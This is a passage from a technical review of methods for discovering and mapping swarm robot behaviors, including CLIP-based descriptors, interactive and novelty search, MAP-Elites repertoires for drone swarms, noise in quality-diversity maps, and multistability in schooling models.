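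*Semantic analysis of behavior in a DNA-functionalized molecular swarm* (Bachard, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP on a swarm of microtubules, tiny protein filaments that molecular motors push across a glass surface. DNA strands on the filaments stick together, which aligns the filaments. Heat loosens the strands, so the filaments should group when cool and scatter when warm.

The researchers ran simulations at nine temperatures and cut the frames into 40,500 pictures. They passed these through CLIP without retraining it, then computed a "semantic dictionary" of 12 typical components. Each picture's CLIP output is approximately a weighted sum of a few of these components, so the weights serve as a short description of the picture. Some components were strong mainly in pictures of scattered filaments and others in pictures of groups, even though the program received no behavior labels.

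Bachard and colleagues then trained a small network to estimate the temperature from the 12 weights and tested it on a new simulation in which the temperature changed. The estimates followed the changes after a short delay, which they attribute to the time the swarm needs to assemble or break up. They report a mean squared error of 0.22 on normalized temperatures and call it low, but if the scale runs from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25.

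The data are also less varied than the number of pictures might suggest, because all 40,500 come from nine runs, one per temperature, with 500 frames per run and nine pieces per frame. The study shows that CLIP can detect large changes in grouping, but it did not compare CLIP with hand-made features or use it to search for new behaviors.

CLIP learned from descriptions as well as pictures, so it might guide novelty search better than the off-the-shelf ResNet18 did on mixed swarms, but neither CLIP study tested it on robots. The 2026 comparison by Jesus and Kuckling covered only hand-made features, so it doesn't show whether a learned embedding would avoid confusing aggregation with dispersion.

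### Differences a network learns to ignore

A learned descriptor depends on the runs in its training set. Mattson and Brown acknowledge that their method assumes that random controllers reflect the true diversity of behavior, and that this becomes less likely as the controller space grows. When a pattern is rare, the network is trained on few examples of it and may place it among common patterns, where novelty search won't reward it. A larger random sample helps only in proportion to how often the pattern occurs. One remedy is to retrain the network on unusual runs that the search finds, but this works only if the network can already distinguish those runs from common ones.

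The altered copies also train the network to ignore some differences. The 2025 method mirrors some pictures, which turns a clockwise ring into a counterclockwise one. Brown's features give these rings opposite signs, while the SimCLR loss rewards the network for treating them alike. In the 2023 method, a 60% crop stretched back to full size makes a ring look 1.67 times as wide, so training discourages the network from using size. Quarter turns similarly discourage it from distinguishing which wall a cluster is against.

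Whether merging these behaviors does harm depends on who will use the map. Neither study tested which differences between behaviors its image changes had removed. A researcher could test this by giving the trained network examples of clockwise and counterclockwise rings, or of clusters at different walls, and comparing the distances between them with those between repeated runs of one controller.

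Images don't capture some behavior. For example, two swarms can move identically while one sends a few radio messages and the other floods the channel. Mattson and Brown suggest combining images with other kinds of data in such cases. The way the program draws the swarm also affects which properties an image shows. Bachard and colleagues colored each filament by its angle so that a still image showed its heading.

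The same behavior can also look different on different robots. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, three robot swarms performed the same set of collective motions, but with differences in scale, shape and timing. Under one rule, the result ranged from a slowly drifting lattice to a constantly moving cloud. A network trained on one platform could mistake the same behavior on another for a new one, or miss a real difference because it had learned to ignore changes in scale.

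Human labels reflect the labeler's interests. Vega and Nowzari argue, in discussing emergence, that what observers recognize depends partly on what they know. The "random" class is especially risky because it can contain anything the labeler found dull. If training treats it like any other class, the model learns to represent all those runs as similar. This should make novelty search less likely to collect many varieties of disorder, but it can also hide an unfamiliar pattern that the labeler mistook for disorder.

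High accuracy does not rule this out, because it measures agreement with human labels. If the same person labels the training and test runs, the network can reproduce that person's blind spots and still score well. Having a second person label the test runs independently would show how much of the accuracy depends on one person's judgment. In 2023, Mattson and colleagues proposed a related study in which people outside the field would judge the behaviors and the researchers would compare what different users found.

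## Letting people or foundation models steer the exploration

People can also guide a search while it is running. In interactive evolution, a program shows several swarms side by side, a person picks the ones that look interesting, and the program mutates or mixes them to produce the next set. The person's choices replace the fitness formula that would otherwise score each swarm. *Guiding Designs of Self-Organizing Swarms* (Sayama, 2013) explains that this helps because performance scores usually rest on simple quantities, such as how far a robot traveled, while the property a designer wants may be hard to express in numbers or unknown until it appears.

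### Recipes for mixed swarms

Sayama presented his Swarm Chemistry system in 2007 and again in 2009. It simulates particles that can move in any direction. Each particle perceives the positions and velocities of all the others within a certain radius. If there are none, it steers at random. Otherwise it follows rules adapted from Reynolds' boids, with strengths set by eight numbers.

| Parameter | Range | Effect |
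|---|---|---|
| Perception radius | 0–300 pixels | How far the particle can see |
| Normal speed | 0–20 pixels per step | The speed it tends toward |
| Maximum speed | 0–40 pixels per step | Its speed limit |
| Cohesion | 0–1 | Pull toward the neighbors' average position |
| Alignment | 0–1 | Pull toward their average velocity |
| Separation | 0–100 | Push away from neighbors, stronger at close range |
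| Random steering | 0–0.5 | Chance of a random turn |
| Self-propulsion | 0–1 | How strongly it returns to its normal speed |

Particles with the same eight values belong to one type, and a recipe lists the types in a swarm and the number of particles of each. One published recipe has 222 particles of four types. The largest group has 97 particles, which detect others up to 227 pixels away and have a normal speed of 3.1 pixels per step. Another 56 detect others only up to 15 pixels away. Their normal speed of 13.6 exceeds their maximum speed of 3.8, a contradiction that an engineer writing the recipe by hand would probably avoid.

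In the first version, a user who picked one swarm got mutated copies of it on the next screen, while picking two gave mixtures of them. Unlike crossover, mixing puts both kinds of swarm into the same space, so a swarm with two types of agent and one with three can produce a swarm with five.

Recipes can therefore keep growing. *Swarm Systems as a Platform for Open-Ended Evolutionary Dynamics* (2024) calls this a "cardinality leap", such as from a finite set of possible designs to an infinite one. In a real swarm, the number of robots limits this growth. A group of 24 one-sensor robots can have at most 24 types, or 96 wheel speeds, so the design space is huge but has a fixed number of dimensions.

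Users of Swarm Chemistry found moving structures they could recognize and name, including "swinger", "rotary" and "walker-follower". The *Swarm Chemistry Homepage* has the simulator and a collection of recipes, so others can run the same swarms.

### What a person notices and what a person rejects

Human judges are useful mainly because they can recognize patterns that no formula in the program describes. In the mixed swarms of Mattson and colleagues, for example, a viewer can recognize the swinging chain called "flail" at a glance, although none of Brown's five features measures it.

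But people also reject patterns they find unattractive. In one of Sayama's experiments, 21 students in teams of three had ten minutes to design an "interesting" swarm, and then the whole group rated every design for how "cool" it was. The best-rated swarms held together and moved in clear patterns, while the worst-rated tended to disperse. Yet an operator who needs robots to cover an area would want to find swarms that disperse.

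The experiment also compared two versions of the program. In the original version, the user could only select swarms, and the program discarded the rest. A later version let the user decide when to mutate, mix, copy or delete individual swarms. Designs from the later version scored significantly higher, but the version and the available operations together explained less than 3% of the variation in ratings. The analysis also treated 588 ratings as independent. That number fits 28 designs rated by 21 students each, so the result depends on far fewer designs than ratings.

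If unpicked swarms are discarded, a user who likes a rotating swarm on the first screen may spend the rest of the session looking at its descendants. When Mattson and colleagues adapted Swarm Chemistry to robots, they put one new random swarm on every screen so the user could switch to something unrelated. Each screen had eight swarms, one or two of them copies of the user's last choice, so a 50-generation session showed between 300 and 350 different swarms. The user still found fewer behaviors this way than when novelty search chose 150 swarms to show.

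User fatigue also limits the method, though Sayama's data provide little evidence about it. In a separate experiment, 21 people used each version for five minutes. They found the later one more controllable, more fun and more satisfying overall, but the fatigue they reported did not differ significantly between versions. Five minutes is too short to test whether people still judge carefully after fifty screens.

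### Evolution without a user

Sayama then built an automated version that runs without a user. In it, 10,000 particles share a square space 5,000 units wide, and each moving particle carries the recipe for a whole swarm. When it hits a resting particle, that particle copies the recipe and starts moving as one of the types it lists. When two moving particles of different types collide, a competition rule decides which one passes its recipe to the other. Copies sometimes contain mutations. The program never scores the swarm as a whole.

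Without a user, the competition rule determined much of what the search could find. When the faster particle won, evolution always ended in a uniform cloud of fast, nearly independent particles. When the slower one won, the swarm changed little and often formed crystal-like patterns. When the particle with more neighbors of its own type won, moving structures held together for a long time, but the rule also suppressed new types, because each mutant started out alone among a local majority. Rewarding longer recipes only filled them with useless types.

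Sayama (2011) produced continuing change by raising mutation rates a hundredfold and disturbing the environment. In one such disturbance, described in *Seeking Open-Ended Evolution in Swarm Chemistry II* (2018), the program picks the left or right half of the space every 2,000 steps and changes the rule there to favor either faster or slower particles. This breaks up established groups and makes room for new ones.

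To measure the results, Sayama and a colleague compared the distances between pairs of particles with the distances expected from random scattering:

D = Σ p(d) ln(p(d)/q(d))

Here p(d) is the share of pairs at distance d in the simulation, and q(d) is the share under random scattering. Suppose random scattering would put 10% of pairs close together and 90% far apart, but the swarm has half its pairs in each group. Then D = 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51, compared with 0 for a randomly scattered swarm.

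They measured exploration separately, by counting colors that had not appeared earlier in the run. Since color represents a particle's type, this counts new parameter settings, which may or may not produce new patterns. Over 12 runs per condition, high mutation with disturbances gave the most exploration. These conditions tended to break structures down at first, and preserved them only after a correction to the collision code, which had wrongly let a particle's perception radius affect whether it collided.

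### Searching with a foundation model

Kumar and colleagues replaced the user with CLIP, the network that relates pictures to text. They used it in three kinds of search.

In a target search, a person types a description, and the program looks for a simulation whose final picture matches it. Each search tested 16 candidates per round for 10,000 rounds, or 160,000 simulations. In Particle Life, a system where six types of particles attract or repel one another according to a 6 × 6 table, a search for "a caterpillar" succeeded only with at least 1,000 particles. An operator could use this kind of search to look for a pattern they fear, but a failed search would not rule the pattern out, because each candidate ran from only one starting state and the pattern might appear from others.

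An open-ended search looks for a simulation that keeps changing. At each sampled time after the first, the program compares the current picture with earlier ones from the same run and records the highest similarity. The score is the average of these values, and lower is better. If the highest similarities are 0.9 for the second picture, 0.8 for the third and 0.7 for the fourth, the score is 0.8. A swarm that settles into a steadily turning ring would score close to 1, because its later pictures all look alike.

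Kumar and colleagues applied this score to all 262,144 rules in a family of cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbors. They ran each rule from 256 random starts, about 67 million runs. Conway's Game of Life, a famous example with unusually rich patterns, ranked in the top 5%. They did not run this search on boids, because early tests suggested that boids do not easily sustain novelty.

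The search closest to behavior mapping is called illumination. It keeps a collection of 8,192 simulations. In each round, the program adds 32 mutated copies, then repeatedly removes the simulation with the smallest average distance to its two nearest neighbors until the collection is back to its original size. Over 100,000 rounds, this amounts to 3.2 million simulations. Unlike novelty search, which usually lets its archive grow, illumination keeps its collection at a fixed size by thinning out crowded regions.

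This search produced the boid patterns described earlier, such as snaking and circling. Each simulation had 128 boids moving at a fixed speed, each steering in response to its 16 neighbors. CLIP received only the image after 1,000 steps, so it could not distinguish a lasting pattern from one that was about to break up.

Kumar and colleagues also blended the parameters of two boid simulations in small steps. The intermediate simulations looked disordered and resembled neither original. If robot controllers behave the same way, a controller with parameters between those of two neighbors on a behavior map may not behave like either of them.

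CLIP could also help decide when to stop a run. In Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, CLIP's output stopped changing at about the time the simulation looked static. Using this as a stopping rule could reduce the risk of ending a run too early, but it would fail for a pattern that pauses before changing again.

CLIP is less certain to match human judgment for swarms. Kumar and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that networks trained on natural images often represent those images as people do. CLIP might miss a difference that matters to a robot operator but rarely appears in captioned pictures.

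### Following curiosity through behavior space

In *Curiosity-driven search for novel non-equilibrium behaviors*, Falk, Roach and colleagues (2022) describe a method for searching systems that don't yet have a suitable descriptor. It starts by simulating random parameter settings and training an autoencoder, a network that compresses each run into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the run from them. It then picks a random target in the space of those numbers, finds the nearest recorded run, makes a small random change to that run's parameters and simulates the result. It retrains the network from time to time as it records more runs.

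Choosing targets in behavior space devotes more simulations to rare behaviors. Suppose one number from 0 to 1 describes a swarm's behavior, with 95 recorded runs near 0 and five near 1. Random sampling would produce the rare behavior about 5% of the time. But if targets are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about half are closest to the five rare runs, so about half the new simulations are variations on those runs.

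Falk and colleagues tested the method on oscillators, which repeat a cycle but do not move through space. In the simplest case, oscillator i changes its phase θᵢ, its position in the cycle, according to:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed and K is the coupling strength. An oscillator slightly behind the others speeds up, and one slightly ahead slows down. (The published formula reverses the difference between phases, which would push the phases apart.) The usual measure of agreement is the same as polarization, with phases in place of headings.

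In theory, synchronization begins at a coupling strength of about K = 0.16 with these settings. The search concentrated on weak coupling, where the rarer unsynchronized behavior occurs. It covered known behaviors more evenly than random sampling, both in this model and in one with two groups of oscillators. However, in the simplest model, compressing the runs with fixed random weights worked even better than compressing them with trained networks. Much of the benefit apparently came from choosing targets in behavior space, whether or not the descriptor was learned.

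A model with three groups and ten parameters produced a behavior that they had not seen before. Every group was synchronized internally and two groups stayed in step, but the third ran at a different rate, so overall agreement rose and fell. They called this a "chiral breather" and studied it in a two-group model. If each group influences the other with strength K, their equation for the phase gap ψ between the groups becomes:

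dψ/dt = −[(K₁₁ − K₂₂) sin α + 2K cos α sin ψ]

K₁₁ and K₂₂ are the coupling strengths within the groups, and α is a fixed phase offset between 0 and 90 degrees. Since sin ψ stays between −1 and 1, the gap cannot settle if |K₁₁ − K₂₂| sin α is greater than 2K cos α. With α at 45 degrees and K at 0.2, the breather appears when the internal strengths differ by more than 0.4. Simulations with 32 oscillators showed the predicted change. The search had found only an example of the behavior, but the equation gives the conditions for it in the simpler model.

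Falk and colleagues also added a human judge. In a model with ten groups and 100 parameters, their first search mostly found complicated behavior in one group at a time. They sorted the results into clusters, gave each cluster a probability of acceptance, and used these probabilities to filter a second search, which found many behaviors involving several groups. Judging each cluster once takes much less effort than viewing every candidate, but the filter may reject an unfamiliar behavior because it resembles a cluster that the person has already dismissed.

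### Who decides, and whether others can repeat it

| Search | Who or what decides what is interesting | Candidates examined | What it simulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Swarm Chemistry | The user, on every screen | As many as the user has time to view | Particles |
| Novelty search with a person | A descriptor picks candidates, and the person saves some | 5,000 simulated, 150 viewed | Two-wheeled robots |
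| Illumination with CLIP | CLIP | 3.2 million | Boids and other artificial-life systems |
| Curiosity-driven search | Compressed data, with an optional human filter | An initial random sample, then targeted runs | Oscillators |

Watching 3.2 million swarms for 20 seconds each would take a person about two years without a break. But someone who views only the candidates that novelty search selects never sees behaviors that the descriptor ranks as ordinary.

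A discovery is much easier to repeat than the search that led to it. With a recipe and a simulator, another researcher can check whether "swinger" appears from different starts. Repeating an interactive search would require a log of every choice, and a new user would probably choose differently. Background affects judgment; Vega and Nowzari note, for example, that engineers tend to call a drone light show a swarm, while biologists and psychologists would disagree. An automated search with published code, a fixed network and recorded random seeds is easier to repeat, but doing so also reproduces the network's blind spots.

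Only Mattson and colleagues searched with simulated robots that had wheels, bodies and limited motor speeds, and even those robots had sensors with unlimited range. Boids and the particles in Swarm Chemistry can sense the position and velocity of neighbors on all sides. A robot with one forward-facing binary sensor cannot measure the quantities needed for cohesion or alignment. It might produce a similar pattern by other means, but a recipe that works for particles is not evidence that it can.

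## Building a repertoire of controllers with MAP-Elites

Novelty search collects unusual behaviors but does not select for how well the controllers perform. MAP-Elites also improves the controllers, because among those with similar behavior it keeps the one with the best score. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first detailed description of the method.

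### Filling the cells

The designer chooses a short behavior descriptor and a score. The program divides the range of each number in the descriptor into intervals, which cuts behavior space into cells, and then searches as follows:

1. Simulate a batch of random controllers and place each one in the cell that matches its descriptor.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of its controller.
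3. Simulate the copy and compute its descriptor and score.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the controller already there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the descriptor consists of speed and spread, each running from 0 to 1 and divided into thirds. This gives a 3 × 3 grid. The score is the share of battery charge left at the end of the run.

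| Controller | Speed | Spread | Score | Cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, random | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.5 | Low speed, high spread | Stored in an empty cell |
| B, copy of A | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.3 | Medium speed, high spread | Stored in an empty cell |
| C, copy of B | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.7 | Low speed, high spread | Replaces A |
| D, copy of B | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.2 | Medium speed, high spread | Discarded, because B scores higher |

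B survives despite scoring lower than A because it competes only within its own cell. A search for battery life alone might have dropped B and never produced C, the best of the four. Mouret and Clune call this "goal switching". They cite an experiment on evolving images in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

The cells can form a regular grid, or they can be Voronoi cells, each containing the points closest to one of a set of chosen centers (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*). MAP-Elites needs many simulations with either layout.

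### Coverage and QD-score

Coverage is the fraction of cells that are filled. In the example it is 2/9, or 22%. The QD-score is the sum of the stored controllers' scores, here 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0.

Both measures depend on the grid. If the program sorts the same four runs into a 2 × 2 grid, they fill two of four cells and coverage is 50%. On a 10 × 10 grid, each run has its own cell, so coverage is 4% and the QD-score is 1.7. The robots can do the same things in all three cases, so coverage can be compared only between searches that use the same axes and cells.

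A QD-score also combines variety and quality into one number. Ten controllers that each score 0.9 and thirty that each score 0.3 both give a QD-score of 9, although an operator might much prefer one set to the other.

Full coverage may be impossible. Mouret and Clune explain that a cell can stay empty because no controller produces that combination of values or because the search failed to find one that does. Readers can't tell from the map alone which reason applies.

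### FFI's swarm with three tasks

In 2018, Engebråten and colleagues at Norway's FFI compared two kinds of controller for surveillance and network creation. One only weighted its inputs, while the other had more parameters and could also hold a chosen distance. Engebråten's 2020 study added a third task, locating a radio transmitter. Every simulated drone contributes to all three tasks at once.

The simulator treats each drone as a point with a top speed of 10 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². Each drone has a radio, a downward-facing camera and a sensor for signal strength. The three tasks supply the axes of the map:

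| Axis | Measurement | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Median number of visits to each square of the search area | 10 |
| Network | Area covered by the largest connected group of drones | 100 |
| Location | Variance of the estimates of the transmitter's position | 10 |

An earlier version of the exploration measure used the average number of visits instead of the median. Evolution produced drones that shuttled between two squares, which raised the average without any real exploration. The location measure still has a weakness, because the estimates can agree closely and mostly be wrong, so a cell with low variance may contain a swarm that consistently reports the wrong place.

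Each drone responds to eight inputs: its six nearest neighbors, the least-visited square next to it and the average estimate of the transmitter's position. For an object at distance d, the strength of the response is:

w(d) = k(2/(1 + e^(−(d − c)/σ)) − 1) − 2t(d − c)e^(−(d − c)²/σ²)

A positive value pulls the drone toward the object and a negative value pushes it away. The first term attracts or repels, and the second can hold the drone at distance c from the object. Engebraaten's example uses k = 5, t = −0.1, c = 500 m and σ = 100 m. A neighbor 600 m away then pulls the drone with a strength of 9.7, one 400 m away pushes it with equal strength, and one at 500 m has no effect. The drone averages its eight responses to set its velocity.

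Each controller has 32 parameters, four for each of its eight inputs. Three have no effect because one input, the direction to the least-visited square, has no distance. One megabyte can hold more than 8,000 such controllers, so even a small drone could carry a whole repertoire.

The score is 1/(‖t‖ + ‖k‖), where t and k are the lists of all the drone's t and k values. It favors weak responses, which should reduce sudden acceleration and battery use. Only the position of the cell records how well the swarm does its tasks. An operator picks a trade-off among the tasks, and the repertoire supplies the gentlest controller found for it.

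Each search tested 40,000 controllers in five simulations each and took about 2,100 hours of processor time. Over eight searches, the repertoires held an average of 2,031 controllers, filling 20.3% of the 10,000 cells.

Engebraaten compares this with 608 controllers in the 2018 repertoire and argues that adding a third task did not shrink the set of workable solutions and seemed to enlarge it. The counts support this only weakly. The 2018 map had 1,000 cells, so its coverage was about 61%, three times that of the later map. The third axis divides each old cell into ten, which makes room for more controllers even if the swarm can do nothing new. The two studies also used different controllers and flight models.

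Engebraaten also tested how much each input contributes by evolving repertoires without it. Removing the nearest neighbor, the least-visited square or the transmitter estimate left significantly fewer controllers in the repertoire. Removing any one of the five more distant neighbors had no significant effect. These results are useful when deciding which sensors to build into a drone, but they do not predict what happens when a sensor fails in flight. The drone would then be running a controller that evolved to use the missing input, while the controllers in these experiments evolved without it.

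### Lucky runs

Two simulations of one controller usually give different scores because the robots start in different places. In each cell, MAP-Elites keeps the controller with the higher score and, in its basic form, never tests it again. Each cell therefore tends to keep a controller that had a lucky run.

Suppose ten controllers in one cell all have a true average score of 0.60, and scores from single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, so the map records about 0.75. With a hundred controllers, the excess grows to about 2.5 standard deviations. The inflated record also keeps out better controllers. A newcomer with a true average of 0.70 has about a 31% chance of beating 0.75 in a single run.

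Noise in the descriptor, by contrast, can send near-copies of one controller to several neighboring cells, where each copy counts as a separate behavior. In FFI's study, all the noise was in the descriptor, because the score depended only on the controller's parameters. The network axis was especially sensitive to it, because its cells were only 0.01 wide.

To measure the damage, Engebraaten simulated every stored controller again, up to 100 times, and sorted the controllers by their average descriptors. Many fell into the same cell:

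| Simulations per controller during the search | Cells filled at first | After 20 further simulations each | After 100 further simulations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 823 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,957 | 857 | 724 |
| 10 | 1,841 | 859 | 743 |

The repertoire built from single runs lost 76% of its filled cells, and one built from ten simulations per controller still lost 60%. Engebraaten also ran one controller 1,000 times and found that each of its three measurements roughly followed a bell curve. Several controllers had been stored at the edge of the map because of unusual runs, and their typical behavior lay farther in. The extreme behaviors, which an operator may most want to use, are therefore among the least reliable entries.

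The simplest remedy is to average several simulations of each controller. Averaging five runs reduces the noise by a factor of √5, so the excess in the ten-controller example falls from 0.15 to about 0.07, but this takes five times as much computation. Reducing the excess to 0.03 takes 25 runs per controller. Engebraaten used five runs because increasing the number to ten changed little.

Testing the repertoire again after the search may be a better use of computing time than running each controller several times during it. Searching with single runs and then testing each stored controller 20 times takes about 99,000 simulations and leaves 823 filled cells. Searching with ten runs per controller and testing in the same way takes about 437,000 and leaves 859. The difference of 36 cells could be chance, since the standard deviation between searches was about 100 cells. But a final test cannot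 recover good controllers that were replaced during the search by ones that scored well by luck, and the counts do not show whether the two methods kept the same behaviors.

Engebraaten suggests two other remedies without testing them. The program could delete controllers after a fixed time, or retest those that have held a cell for a long time. Both would remove some controllers that scored well by luck, but would use simulations that could have gone to new controllers. Larger cells reduce misplacement without extra simulations, but give the operator a coarser choice of behaviors.

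### Repertoires of readable programs and of modules

FFI's controllers are lists of 32 numbers, which are hard for a person to interpret. In *A Quality-Diversity Approach to Evolving a Repertoire of Diverse Behaviour-Trees* (2023), Montague, Hart and colleagues evolved behavior trees instead. A behavior tree is a program made of conditions, such as "if in nest", and actions, such as "stop", connected by nodes that determine which to try next. A person can read the tree and follow what the robot will do.

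They simulated nine robots and ran MAP-Elites separately for three simple goals: moving toward food, moving toward the nest and gathering closer together. The grid had 8 × 8 × 8 cells, each holding up to three trees. For comparison, they evolved trees with ordinary genetic programming, which selected only for the goal.

MAP-Elites had significantly higher coverage and QD-scores for all three goals. Its best trees were about as good as those from genetic programming for food and gathering, and better for the nest, so searching for variety did not measurably reduce quality. A version of genetic programming that evolved trees for all three goals together also built large repertoires. It produced 255 trees per goal in one run, compared with 283 to 305 for MAP-Elites.

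The axes of this map capture little of the swarm's collective behavior. One compares forward with backward movement, and another compares clockwise with counterclockwise turns. The third is the ratio of condition nodes to action nodes, so two trees that move the robots identically can fill different cells because one includes an unnecessary check. Higher coverage therefore means a greater variety of programs and individual movements, but not necessarily of collective behaviors.

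Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari (2023) present Nata, a method that uses novelty search to generate a repertoire of small neural networks, then automatically assembles swarm software with these networks as modules. Earlier automatic methods used modules that an expert had written by hand. The modular approach is a response to the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the real world. Hasselmann notes that neural networks evolved directly for a task are susceptible to this gap.

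Later projects have applied these ideas to other robots. Mkhatshwa and Nitschke's *Body and Brain Quality-Diversity in Robot Swarms* varies the robots' sensors and motors as well as their controllers, so the search covers many capability models instead of one. Uptmoor's *Evolving Behaviour Trees to Control a Swarm of Flapping-Wing Micro Aerial Vehicles* (2025) evolves behavior trees for small drones that explore greenhouses.

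### A map on every robot

The searches described so far keep their map on one central computer. Robots out of range of that computer could not update the map. In *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Hart, Steyven and Paechter (2018) therefore gave each of 200 simulated robots its own map.

The robots collected red and blue tokens in a round arena. Each robot's map had 15 × 15 cells, with one axis for the greatest distance the robot reached from its starting point and the other for the ratio of red to blue tokens. The score was the number of tokens collected. While moving, a robot broadcast its map to others in range. After 800 time steps, it chose a controller from the maps it had received, mutated it and ran the mutated version.

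After 1,000 generations, the active robots in a typical swarm showed between 87 and 94 distinct behaviors, depending on how they combined the maps they received. An older method that shared only the current controllers produced 69. The new method's extra behaviors often scored lower. For example, a robot that takes only blue tokens collects fewer than one that takes both colors, but it could keep working if the red ones disappeared. Hart and colleagues expected such variety to make a swarm more robust but left testing this for later work.

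Merging the 200 maps from one run filled all 225 cells. Luck probably accounts for part of that result, because the merged map draws on up to 200,000 trials, nearly 900 per cell, and each controller's score depended on which robots and tokens happened to be nearby. The map also describes how individual robots behaved when surrounded by others with different controllers. If all 200 robots ran the same stored controller, they could behave quite differently.

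### Recovering from faults

A repertoire may also help a damaged swarm. If one robot's motor weakens and another's sensor fails, a different stored controller might work better than the one that was best before. Engineers can't prepare a controller for every combination of faults, because if each of ten robots has one of eight possible faults, there are more than a billion combinations.

In *QED*, Bossens and Tarapore (2020) evolve a repertoire of controllers in simulation and search it for a better one after faults occur. They tested this with ten simulated two-wheeled robots on five tasks, including flocking and patrolling, and injected eight kinds of sensor and motor fault at random. Searching the repertoire reduced the impact of the faults by a factor of two to three, so a fault that would otherwise have lowered performance by 24% would lower it by between 8% and 12%.

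Their paper also compares ways of defining the cells. Three of the repertoires used behavior descriptors, and the fourth, called Quality-Environment-Diversity (QED), used features of the environment. Its six axes are the robots' top speed, the number of robots, the size of the arena, the number of obstacles and the ranges of two sensors. Each axis has four values, which gives 4,096 environments. The program tests every new controller in one randomly chosen environment and keeps it if it beats the best controller so far for that environment.

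According to Bossens and Tarapore, this repertoire had more diverse behaviors than the others and could help swarms recover from high-impact faults. One possible reason is that a controller evolved for slow robots or short-range sensors already suits a swarm with weak motors or damaged sensors.

Coverage means almost nothing for such a map. The program chooses the environment, and any controller can fill an empty cell, so every cell will fill if the search runs long enough. The map also doesn't show how one controller behaves in different environments, because each controller runs in only one, so an approver would still have to test the controllers in others.

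The search after a fault also takes place in the field, where the damaged swarm has to try controllers that may perform badly. *Rapidly adapting robot swarms with Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) uses Bayesian optimization to speed up this search, choosing what to try next based on the results of earlier trials.

### Switching between approved controllers

A swarm with a fixed repertoire is easier to approve than one that keeps learning after deployment, because its controllers form a finite list. A reviewer can test each controller, remove the unacceptable ones and check that the robots carry exactly the approved files.

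But testing the controllers one at a time doesn't show what happens when the swarm switches between them. Engebraaten picked 16 controllers from the edge of the combined repertoire, which allow 16 × 15 = 240 switches, and published results for four of these switches. In each, the swarm flew under one controller until time 900 and then switched to another. After a brief reorganization, all three task measurements settled at new values.

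The published curves are averages over 1,000 simulations, and Engebraaten acknowledges that averaging removes the variation between runs. In one of the four switches, the network measurement briefly spiked, probably because the drones bunched together on the way to their new positions. Real drones could collide at that point, and an average could hide a few near misses. A safety test would need to record the smallest distance between drones in every run.

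Engebraaten's controllers have no memory, so a switch between them carries over no internal state, but the drones still start from wherever the previous behavior left them. A controller tested from random positions may never have started from a tight cluster or a ring. If it can settle into more than one lasting pattern, the earlier behavior may determine which one appears.

Radio delays also complicate switching between controllers. If half the drones receive the command to switch a few seconds late, the swarm briefly runs two controllers at once. As in the mixed swarms of Mattson and colleagues, its behavior may then be hard to predict from either controller alone. Tests of a switch should therefore include late and lost messages.

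The number of possible switches between controllers grows roughly with the square of the repertoire's size. FFI's strictest test of the five-simulation search left 724 controllers, which allow 523,452 switches. The swarm could instead return to one well-tested controller, such as one that keeps the drones widely spaced, before every change. That would leave 1,446 switches to test, or 30 for the 16 selected controllers. Each change would take longer because the swarm would have to settle into the intermediate behavior first. Some of FFI's behaviors took a couple of minutes of simulated time to settle.

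## When one controller produces several behaviors

Some controllers produce several behaviors, so a single point on a behavior map cannot fully represent them. The same robots, running the same program in the same arena, may gather in a cluster on one run and form a rotating ring on the next, and either pattern would last if undisturbed. A swarm is multistable if it has several lasting collective behaviors under the same controller and conditions, and bistable if it has two.

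### A ball in two valleys

A ball released in a landscape with two valleys comes to rest on one of the valley floors, depending on where it starts. Each floor is an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it are its basin of attraction. If the ground shakes, the ball may eventually hop over the ridge into the other valley, which is called noise-driven switching. If the landscape slowly tilts until the ball's valley disappears, the ball rolls into the other valley and stays there even after the landscape tilts back and the first valley returns. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

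The ball's position corresponds to the swarm's state, which is the position and heading of every robot plus anything the robots hold in memory. An attractor is a set of states that the swarm approaches and then leaves only if something disturbs it. The robots may keep moving within an attractor, as they do in a rotating ring. Even robots without memory can show hysteresis, because their arrangement depends on what they did before.

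Switching is very sensitive to noise. Kramers' formula estimates how long a system stays in one valley on average, if the ridge has height ΔU and the noise has strength σ:

average stay ∝ exp(2ΔU/σ²)

Suppose the exponent is 10 for the real robots. A simulator with 10% too little noise raises it to 10/0.81, or 12.3, and so overstates the average stay about tenfold.

### Memory in a model of schooling fish

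In the 2002 model of Couzin and colleagues, each simulated fish turns away from any neighbor less than one unit away. If no neighbor is that close, it aligns with neighbors within a radius rₒ and steers toward those farther off, up to 14 units away. The model had 100 fish swimming at 3 units per second, with a small random error in each new heading.

The researchers raised rₒ in steps, holding each value for 2,000 time steps (200 simulated seconds), then lowered it the same way, and averaged the results of 15 repeats. On the way up, the group was a disordered swarm near rₒ = 1, began milling around an empty center at about 1.5 and swam in parallel above 2.5. On the way down, it stayed parallel until rₒ fell below 1.5, then became disordered without milling. At rₒ = 2, the same rules therefore produced either milling or parallel swimming, depending on whether rₒ had been rising or falling.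 *Spatial Models of bistability in biological collectives* (2007) uses methods from control theory to examine similar hysteresis between circular and parallel motion.

Hysteresis looks like proof of two attractors, but Chan and Kanso dispute this in *Noise-induced collective memory in schooling fish*. They ran the model 300 times from random starts for each of many sizes of the alignment zone. All runs ended in milling at sizes up to 2.8 and in parallel swimming from 3.4 upward. At 3.1, about half ended each way. They propose that polarization P follows:

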